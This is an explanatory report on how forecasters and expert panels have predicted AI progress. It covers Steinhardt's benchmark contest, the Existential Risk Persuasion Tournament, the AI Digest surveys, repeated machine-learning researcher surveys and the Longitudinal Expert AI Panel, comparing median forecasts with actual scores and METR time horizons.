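In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour forecasting the next year's scores. Their reasoning about the MATH benchmark shows how much a forecaster has to add to a trend line.

The best score had risen from 6.9% on 5 March 2021 to 50.3% on 30 June 2022, which is 43.4 points in 15.8 months. A straight line through those two scores gives:

monthly gain = 43.4 / 15.8 ≈ 2.74 points

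score in June 2023 = 50.3 + 12 × 2.74 ≈ 83%

Steinhardt rounded the monthly gain up to 2.9 points and got 85%. But on other benchmarks, a sudden jump had usually led to slower gains, so he guessed that MATH scores would rise only 60% as fast as before. That brings the forecast down to about 70%. He also listed possible sources of improvement, such as more training data and better ways of choosing among a model's answers. He settled on a median of 73%, partly because Metaculus, which combines its users' forecasts, had a median of 74%. The actual score was 69.6%.

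For MMLU, Steinhardt estimated past progress at about 1.2 points a month, and a straight line from the June 2022 score gives 82%.

| | MATH | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best score in June 2022 | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Straight-line forecast for June 2023 | 83% | 82% |
| Hypermind's median in July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Best score in June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The straight-line forecast was almost 14 points too high on MATH and more than 4 points too low on MMLU. Assuming a slowdown, as people do when they damp a trend, greatly improved the MATH forecast but would have made the MMLU forecast worse.

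A more complex curve would not have improved the MATH forecast. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found that overall benchmark scores rise along something like an S-curve as training compute grows. But two points are too few to show where a curve will bend, and a standard S-curve drawn through the two MATH scores by date gives 88% for June 2023, which is further off than the straight line.

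The contest's rules also affected who looked accurate. Another method in the paper behind the 69.6% scored about 10 points higher, but it used training data that the rules excluded. If that score had counted, Steinhardt's and Metaculus's forecasts would have been too low instead of slightly too high. Steinhardt also judged any unclear cases on MATH, which he admitted was "perhaps a bit sketchy".

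Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first for 2023, just ahead of himself, and Hypermind last. Hypermind's forecasters had about a month longer to answer. Everyone could see the same past scores, so access to the data can't explain why some did better than others.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate (Hadshar 2023, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*).

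By 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions were known. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
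| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. A general improvement in language models raises all the scores, so the four outcomes are not independent. The forecasts were still poor for people who had seen past scores, had four months and had a reason to be accurate.

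The MATH forecasts show how one new score can change predictions. In the first stage, superforecasters gave only about a 5% chance that the best MATH score would be above 55% in 2024, although Minerva reached 50% around the time they answered. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to anticipate Minerva, while the AI experts may have heard of it in time. The superforecasters gave much higher forecasts by the final stage. One participant cited Steinhardt's contest as a warning against underestimating future progress, so at least one entrant had learned from earlier forecasting errors as well as from the scores.

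Exchanging arguments did much less to bring the two groups together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Superforecasters' final median date for the arrival of advanced AI was 2060, and AI experts' was 2046. The standard deviation of their answers fell by 38% among superforecasters and rose by 35% among AI experts, though only nine of those experts answered.

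Some teams argued for earlier dates because scaling laws might continue to hold, and others argued for later dates because the laws might fail and AI would then need new breakthroughs.

The experts may also have had limited knowledge of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, as saying that he did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he dealt with only a small fraction of the participants.

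The experts may have done better on AI because they expect more from the technology they study, not because they understood the trends better. High expectations help when progress is fast. Experts on climate technology also expected faster change than superforecasters did, and that made them less accurate. Their median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes, compared with the superforecasters' 0.32 million and an actual figure of 0.01 million.

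Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, so this comparison doesn't show that extending the trend beats forecasters on AI in particular.

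A 2021 analysis of 64 settled AI questions, cited in a review on the website of the funder Open Philanthropy, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters tended to overestimate the pace of AI progress rather than underestimate it.

### The survey of forecasts for 2025

In late 2024, AI Digest began a survey on how AI would progress in 2025. It drew 421 forecasters, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

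The organisers gave entrants the best scores so far on five benchmarks related to AI research. During the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best scores on SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The best RE-Bench score also rose slightly, but it belonged to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Benchmark | Best score at first | After o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
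| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | no change | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | no change | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, which scores AI against a human expert baseline of 1, but it was 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the outcome was listed as 66.3%. The outcome was later corrected to 72.6%, which made the forecast almost 13 points too low.

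On Cybench, some forecasters apparently did not extend the trend. A few dozen people explained their answers, and Epoch AI found that some argued only that the benchmark was hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of drawing attention to the risk of cyberattacks.

On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected too much progress. Some reasoned that companies were training specifically for this benchmark, or that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, overestimated progress by even more. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

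About a third of forecasters also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of those ranges contained it, from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified. These forecasters judged their own uncertainty well, unlike the Hypermind crowd of 2021.

Entrants did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it.

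An outdated starting figure made the revenue forecast worse. The organisers had listed revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the listed figure. The same growth from the correct starting point would have given almost $22 billion, so the outdated figure could account for about two-fifths of the shortfall. Entrants who trust the past data they see will carry any errors in that data into their forecasts.

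### Why the 2025 benchmark forecasts were closer

The 2025 forecasts were made about a year ahead, which might help explain why they did better than the XPT forecasts, most of which were made two or more years ahead. The shorter horizon doesn't explain the improvement over Steinhardt's 2021 contest, where the worst errors were in forecasts made only ten months ahead.

A longer record on each benchmark can't be the whole explanation either. FrontierMath was about a month old when OpenAI announced o3, so forecasters had no more of a trend to work from than entrants had on MATH in 2021. But they had a longer record of other benchmarks, on which scores had often risen slowly and then very quickly. Anyone who had followed the earlier contests also knew that forecasters had underestimated scores on MATH and MMLU.

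The forecasters were also different. Readers of a newsletter about AI progress probably expect more of it than most people do, so they will look accurate in a year of fast progress even if they read the data poorly. But those who expected human-level machines by 2030 or earlier gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest and scored slightly worse overall, though the difference in scores could be due to chance (p = 0.39).

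This result also limits what the survey can show about timelines. People who expected human-level machines later forecast the benchmarks just as well as those who expected them sooner. Some of them may doubt that high scores mean human-level AI is near. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests it would be naive to conclude that AI is on track for human-level machines in 2030, the group's median, because the benchmark forecasts were about right. In the XPT, likewise, accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with people's views of long-term risk.

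Luck played a part in at least one of the best forecasts. On FrontierMath, the median before the o3 announcement was about 30 percentage points too low, and the median afterwards was about 10 points too high. The combined median of 40% was almost exactly right because these errors cancelled out. If more people had answered before the announcement, the combined median would have been too low.

Other crowds missed the FrontierMath result in both directions. On Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, 15 forecasters at one point predicted 65.7%, about 25 points too high. Traders on the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* at one point gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%, which was too low. These crowds answered at different times and could see different results, so comparing them is a poor way to judge which was more skilled.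 But their misses suggest that one crowd's accurate forecast is weak evidence that people can predict the benchmark reliably.

The most likely explanation is a combination of forecasters who expected fast progress, a record of earlier surprises, and some luck in the exact numbers. The survey can't show how much each contributed.

### Forecasts before and after o3

The survey's entrants also saw different past scores depending on whether they answered before or after the o3 announcement. AI Futures Project counts 138 who answered before it and 275 who answered after. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* found that the later forecasts were generally more optimistic about AI progress.

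The change was especially large on FrontierMath, where the best score had risen from 2% to 24%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that 24% was already higher than the early group's median forecast for the end of 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, the median forecast rose about 40 points in response to this 22-point rise, from roughly 10% before the announcement to roughly 50% after it.

Forecasts can reasonably change by more than the score did, because a sudden jump also changes the expected rate of progress. In this case the change turned out to be somewhat too large. Part of the excess may have come from the 24% figure, which was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's later tests of o3 found only about 19%.

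This comparison comes closest, of the evidence from these contests, to showing the effect of seeing a score, but people chose when to answer. Those who answered late may have joined because the announcement excited them, or may have expected faster progress all along. They saw the publicity around o3 as well as its score. Some late entrants might not have used the new figures, because the organisers updated the listed scores only several weeks after the survey opened.

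Organisers could remove most of these problems by showing a chart of past scores to a random half of entrants and having everyone answer in one sitting, before they could look the scores up.

### The survey of forecasts for 2026

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a matching survey for 2026, which closed on 25 January. Its subjects include benchmark scores, company revenue and public opinion. The outcomes depend on where things stand on 31 December 2026, so full results are not yet available.

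One question is how quickly METR's time horizons will double in 2026. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* at one point had a median forecast of just under four months and put a 5% chance on more than seven months. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is close to that median. The question may be settled by a different figure, because the survey has its own method of calculating the doubling time and will use METR's new tasks only if they are comparable in difficulty to the old ones.

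METR's staff also gave estimates in an informal poll described in *Best METR time horizons in 2026*. Twelve of them gave an average chance of 68% that the best 50% time horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of the year, and 10 gave an average chance of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. The best measurement so far is 27 hours.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey. Cotra's median forecast for AI's time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and the time horizon is already longer than that. Cotra had started from the long-run trend, which implied slightly less than 20 hours, and raised the estimate in case growth had sped up.

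## Expert surveys repeated as AI advanced

Each forecasting contest had different entrants, so forecasts could change from one contest to the next for that reason alone. Asking experts the same survey question again as AI improves shows more clearly whether expectations have changed, especially if the same experts answer each time.

### Machine-learning researchers, 2016 to 2023

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018). They asked some of the researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. Similar surveys followed in 2022 and 2023. The table shows the year by which the researchers' combined forecast reached a 50% chance of each outcome.

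| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed in the first six years, although Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws and OpenAI released GPT-3 during that time. The date then moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 survey, which came before ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey, which came after GPT-4. Products that anyone could try may have changed researchers' expectations more than published trends did. But most respondents were different each time, and the 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two.

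A 2019 survey recontacted some researchers from an earlier survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Baobao Zhang and colleagues report that this group's combined forecast for human-level AI moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small and the change could have been due to chance. Forecasts for several nearer milestones became earlier, so researchers could see faster progress than expected on particular tasks without expecting human-level AI any sooner.

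The wording of the question affected the forecasts much more than the passing years did. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the forecast dates for the two were 69 years apart in 2023, and further apart in the earlier surveys. The 2023 gap was about five times as large as the fall between 2022 and 2023. Yarrow Bouchard points out the gap between the two questions in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), though a researcher replied that people could reasonably dispute whether they mean the same thing.

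Researchers who know the trends also disagree about where the trends lead. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield artificial general intelligence (AGI). The question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so someone could have given that answer and still expected a new method to produce AGI soon.

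### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people roughly once a month. The Forecasting Research Institute started it in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three surveys. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. It also had 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

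People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about advanced AI is common, made up 28% of the experts who responded but 14% of the original invitation list. Staff of top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents compared with 18% of the list. Murphy and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and the main results hardly changed.

The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, superforecasters $83 and members of the public $8. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90. Each question comes with background information and, where possible, past data. On many questions, people can enter a forecast by dragging points on a chart that continues the historical series. LEAP often measures what people expect just after seeing past figures. But because every panellist gets the same material, it can't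 show how seeing those figures affects their forecasts.

Many questions ask for three numbers, a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile. The institute rewards accuracy with a score that penalises errors differently for each one. If someone's forecast for quantile q is f and the outcome is x, the penalty is:

q · (x − f) if x is at least f, or (1 − q) · (f − x) if x is below f

Suppose a panellist's 75th percentile for a time horizon is 5 hours. If the outcome is 7 hours, the penalty is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. If it is 3 hours, the penalty is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. Because the penalty for guessing too low is three times the penalty for guessing too high by the same amount, panellists expect the best score when they report the number they really believe the outcome has a 25% chance of exceeding.

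Past figures can mislead forecasters as well as inform them. When LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, it told panellists that the current share was about 2%. The median expert forecast 18%, nine times that figure. A newer version of the study behind the 2% figure gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. Starting from 4.1% would have raised the median forecast to about 37% if experts were multiplying the current share, but only to about 20% if they were adding percentage points to it.

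### The same trends, different conclusions

LEAP also asks people to explain their forecasts, and in their explanations experts drew opposite conclusions from the same data. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, one expert noted jumps of about five points every couple of months and expected them to get larger as scores approached 50%. Others thought the fastest progress was over and scores were nearing the flat end of an S-curve.

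The first survey included a question about the general speed of AI progress. One expert calculated from METR's results that time horizons were growing four- to tenfold a year, and concluded that AI would handle weeks or months of work by the late 2020s. Others cited the steep gains from larger models, more data and more compute. Experts who expected slow progress pointed to shortages of energy and good training data, or thought AI would need a new design. Few of them disputed the past trend, but they doubted that it would last or lead to the abilities in the question.

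Murphy and colleagues found almost no sign that computer scientists and industry staff expected faster progress than economists and policy specialists, as they should have if familiarity with AI trends determined people's forecasts. They compared every pair of expert groups on every forecast with a clear link to AI progress, and only 32 of the 408 differences (7.8%) were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The groups were small, so modest differences could have gone unnoticed, but people who build AI systems evidently don't interpret the trends very differently from economists.

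Superforecasters' answers were statistically indistinguishable from experts' on 69% of the forecasts. When the two groups differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. The public expected less progress than experts on 71% of the forecasts. This may be because they knew less about recent progress, but they also differed from the experts in many other ways.

### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

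Experts shown FrontierMath's past scores expected progress to slow. The best score had risen from 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025, or about 1.8 points a month. At that rate, it would reach 75% in late 2027. The median expert expected 75% by the end of 2030, about three years later.

That forecast covered the benchmark's first three tiers. Some sceptics justified low forecasts on another mathematics question by noting that AI solved fewer than 10% of problems in the harder fourth tier. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* AI has almost certainly passed 75% on the easier tiers too, more than four years before the date the experts forecast.

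The other question was whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set in mathematics. In mid-2025 the median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, was proved with the help of AI in November 2026. Some of the low forecasts may have been more reasonable than they look, because the prize rules require a two-year wait after publication, and several panellists thought this made the earlier dates nearly impossible whatever AI could do.

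Experts also underestimated AI's progress in programming. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached the 33% forecast for 2030 within weeks of the survey closing.

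The size of the jump is less certain than its direction. A reader commented that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. Each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so experts who expected 14% in 2026 were expecting about two correct answers.

### Expected impact after nine months

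LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question was how much AI will have affected society by 2040, measured on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver modelled on the Richter scale. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and the Industrial Revolution at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"). Level 10 is for events that change the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans. Panellists divide 100% probability among levels 5 to 10.

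A person's expected level is the sum of each level multiplied by its probability. The Forecasting Research Institute compared people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Mid-2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is the same as moving 20 percentage points of probability up by one level. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome also rose, from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters moved from level 7 to level 8.

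Most people changed little. Of those who answered twice, 74% ended within one point of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. So after nine months of the same public evidence about AI, some people had revised their answers in opposite directions. Some of this movement is probably noise, since people rarely give the same probabilities twice even if they have learned nothing.

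The superforecasters began below the experts and closed more than half of the gap, which fell from 0.36 to 0.17. Four months of argument in the 2022 tournament had barely changed either side's views, but actual advances in AI may have persuaded the superforecasters. The public started lowest and moved least, perhaps because its members followed those advances less closely. LEAP did not test either explanation, and in those nine months panellists also saw plenty of news about AI besides evidence of its capabilities.

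The measure has limits too. The institute considers the impact question inherently subjective and will not score it, so panellists had no prize for answering it accurately. The question also combines what AI will be able to do with how society will use it. Someone who now expects human-level AI five years sooner, but expects the same effect on society by 2040, would give the same answer as before.

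The eighth wave also asked about AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

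The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century. To find the date by which an expert with these views gives AGI an even chance overall, we need the year in which the conditional chance reaches:

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

This is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so the date is roughly 2057. When LEAP repeats the question, the results will show whether the same people have changed their dates.

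### The time-horizon forecasts

In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert also forecast an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, compared with 3.5 hours for the median superforecaster and 3 hours for the median member of the public.

The best horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, with about 8.4 months left in the year. The table projects the horizon at the end of the year under different doubling times. METR calculated most of these doubling times for 50% horizons, but it finds very similar trends for 50% and 80% horizons.

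| Doubling time | Basis for the rate | 80% horizon at end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | METR's first results, March 2025 | 3.4 hours |
| 196 days | METR's January 2026 trend since 2019 | 3.7 hours |
| 4 months | METR's July 2025 suggestion for growth since 2024 | 6.4 hours |
| 131 days | METR's January 2026 trend since 2023 | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 trend since 2024 | 10.9 hours |

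The experts' median forecast matches the seven-month trend almost exactly. METR had published evidence of faster growth three months before the survey, but the median barely reflected it. Some experts may have remembered only the original doubling time, which had received a lot of attention. Others may have known about the faster rate and expected it to slow. The match could also be a coincidence, because the median of many forecasts can match a trend that few of the forecasters used.

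On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This record was already within 18 minutes of the experts' median forecast for the end of the year, which was 3 hours and 24 minutes. If the horizon kept growing at the old rate, doubling every seven months, it would reach about 6.7 hours by the end of December. That projection may be somewhat high, because it starts just after a large jump, and records often stand for a while before another model beats them.

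METR's November measurements suggest that the record has now passed all three medians. The best 50% horizon is about 27 hours, and 80% horizons have typically been four to six times shorter, which would put the best 80% horizon at roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. This is only an estimate, and METR used new tasks for the November measurements. Still, the experts' median was too low unless the 80% horizon is at least about eight times shorter than the 50% horizon.

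The official result also depends on which models METR tests. METR warns against treating its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The measurements are also uncertain. METR (2026) reports that even after the January revision, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. The seven-month and four-month projections for the end of 2026 differ by a factor of only 1.9, so a single measurement may not show which rate was right.

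The experts' median date for reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Growth from 3.4 hours to 8 hours is about 1.2 doublings. If the experts' two medians describe one typical forecast, it implies that the horizon doubles every seven months in 2026 and then about every two and a half to three years. The superforecasters' medians imply a smaller slowdown, to a doubling every 10 to 20 months.

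The two medians may not come from the same experts, so perhaps nobody held exactly this view, but the public's two medians show the same pattern. If the best 80% horizon is now 4.5 hours and doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in about six months, around mid-2027. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as it has recently, it will take about three months.

### Faster AI and its effects on the economy

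People can agree about how quickly AI is improving and still make very different forecasts of its effects. Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, people who work in AI and AI policy, superforecasters, and the public. They found that experts' economic forecasts differed mainly because the experts disagreed about AI's effects.

Forecasters' views about AI's pace can be separated from their views about its effects. In a hypothetical survey, each forecaster gives the probability of rapid AI progress, the economic growth rate they expect if it happens, and the rate they expect if it doesn't. Their overall growth forecast is the average of the two rates, weighted by the probability of each scenario.

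| Forecaster | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20% | 3% | 2% | 2.2% |
| B | 40% | 3% | 2% | 2.4% |
| C | 20% | 8% | 2% | 3.2% |

Forecaster B considers rapid progress twice as likely as A does, but their growth forecasts differ by only 0.2 points. C agrees with A about the pace of AI progress but expects it to have much larger effects, and their growth forecasts differ by a full point. If a chart of AI trends persuaded A to adopt B's view of progress, A's growth forecast would barely change, so researchers who measured only growth forecasts could easily conclude that the chart had no effect.

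The same chart would change C's growth forecast much more. If it raised C's chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40%, the growth forecast would rise from 3.2% to 4.4%. So evidence about AI progress can change people's other forecasts by different amounts, depending on what consequences they expect AI to have.

Researchers have a similar disagreement about automating AI research. In August 2025, METR (2025) described a pilot survey it had run with the Forecasting Research Institute on whether AI could greatly speed up its own development. METR noted that researchers were getting better at measuring AI's ability to do this work but still disagreed significantly about what the measurements implied. Some thought automating AI research would transform the economy, while others doubted the effects would be so dramatic.

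### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's most criticised question presents three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms every freelance software engineer and can write a novel good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. Respondents predict what percentage of LEAP panellists will choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality.

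The first version of the report said that the average expert saw a 23% *chance* of the rapid scenario. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a pseudonymous writer called titotal pointed out that panellists had been asked for a share of votes, which is a different quantity. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and 20% to choose it by mistake if it does not. The share they should expect is:

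0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

This person would answer 36%, not 23%. Nobody knows how many people made this calculation, so it is hard to infer their real beliefs from their answers. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The description is now accurate, but readers still can't tell which question people thought they were answering.

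The institute asked about votes because experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. A direct question would then have no clear answer to score, but the institute can count votes. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, gave the example of a stubborn panellist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking that person to predict everyone else's votes can still produce useful information. titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable, but recommended also asking for people's own probabilities. This seems the better design, because researchers could then see both what people believe and how they expect others to vote.

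Bouchard separately objected that even the slow scenario requires a lot of progress. Panellists could not choose a scenario in which AI barely improved, so they might have treated the slow scenario as the minimum possible progress. Bouchard noted that forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032. A co-author of the report replied that "best matching" covers outcomes with less progress than the slow scenario, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario's level.

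The reply addresses the logic of the question but not how the choices might influence people. Both sides are also partly right about the scenario. In mid-2025, extending METR's trend at its slowest published rate would have put the 50% horizon at eight hours within about a year and a half, so the software part of the slow scenario was unambitious, but the household robot was much more demanding. Forecasters could therefore find the scenario too slow if they closely followed software trends, or too fast if they followed robotics.

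To measure the effect of wording, researchers would need to give different versions of the questions to randomly chosen people. Bouchard cites an earlier survey by the institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of rare events such as lightning strikes. The report's author argued that this problem was particular to very small probabilities, but agreed that wording always matters and said that LEAP was running its own tests of wording.

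The scenarios are still in use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, on LEAP's tenth wave, describes what panellists think rapid progress could bring, including a ten-year rise in life expectancy. These criticisms apply less to the changes in expected impact between 2025 and 2026, which come from a different question. Panellists answered that question on the same scale both times, so any upward or downward bias from its wording should largely cancel out when the two years' answers are compared.

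## Forecasters who published their revisions

The LEAP surveys record when an expert's forecast changes, but rarely every step that led to the new forecast. A few people who follow AI trends closely have published their forecasts, revisions and reasoning in enough detail to check. They already knew the trends, so they mostly changed their minds when AI did better or worse than they had expected.

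### Early readers of scaling laws

In 2019, several people who later founded Anthropic worked out scaling laws for language models at OpenAI, then led the effort to train GPT-3. Anthropic has written that many of its staff have thought since then that very rapid progress is likely.

They needed more than the scaling laws to reach that view. Anthropic says it seemed possible in 2019 that AI would get stuck on logical reasoning, long-term memory or handling images as well as text. The company grew more confident as models overcame several of these obstacles. Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper, describes a perspective that "slowly shifted" after 2018 in his slides for *Human Level AI by 2030?*. Around 2021 the same talk had the more modest title "Scaling Laws, GPT-3, and Self-Supervision". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2 was the decisive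 moment for him in 2019, so seeing what a model could do may have mattered as much as the scaling curves.

Other people concluded from the growth in computing power that progress would stall. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the compute used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. If that continued, a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, which no developer could pay. Progress would therefore stop unless human-level AI arrived first. This argument comes from a forum user's later recollection, so it is unclear how many people believed it.

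Both groups could accept the same scaling law, but they disagreed about whether developers could afford enough compute to reach advanced AI. The sceptics assumed the money would run out before then. Anthropic thought spending could grow much further, because training a model still cost far less than a large scientific project such as the Hubble Space Telescope.

The sceptics' conclusion also depended heavily on the doubling time. The table shows how the cost of a $10 million training run would change over five years if the price of computing stayed the same.

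| Doubling time of compute | Growth in five years | Cost after five years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.4 months | about 205,000 times | $2 trillion |
| 6 months | 1,024 times | $10 billion |
| 10 months | 64 times | $640 million |

Later estimates put the doubling time for compute at roughly 6 to 10 months. Hoffmann and colleagues also found that developers could train better models with the same compute. Someone who had expected costs to end progress by 2025 now had a reason to expect progress to last longer, because compute was growing more slowly.

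In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei said that developers could run out of data or compute, though he wouldn't bet on either. Willison (2024) quotes him calling scaling laws "empirical regularities" that he would bet on but isn't sure of.

Confidence in scaling also doesn't settle the date. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt, who also expected scaling to bring fast progress, gave this only about a 6% chance in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

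### Greenblatt's two revisions

Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. At the start of 2025 he thought AI might improve very quickly that year, because developers were greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. He thought the best 50% time horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short.

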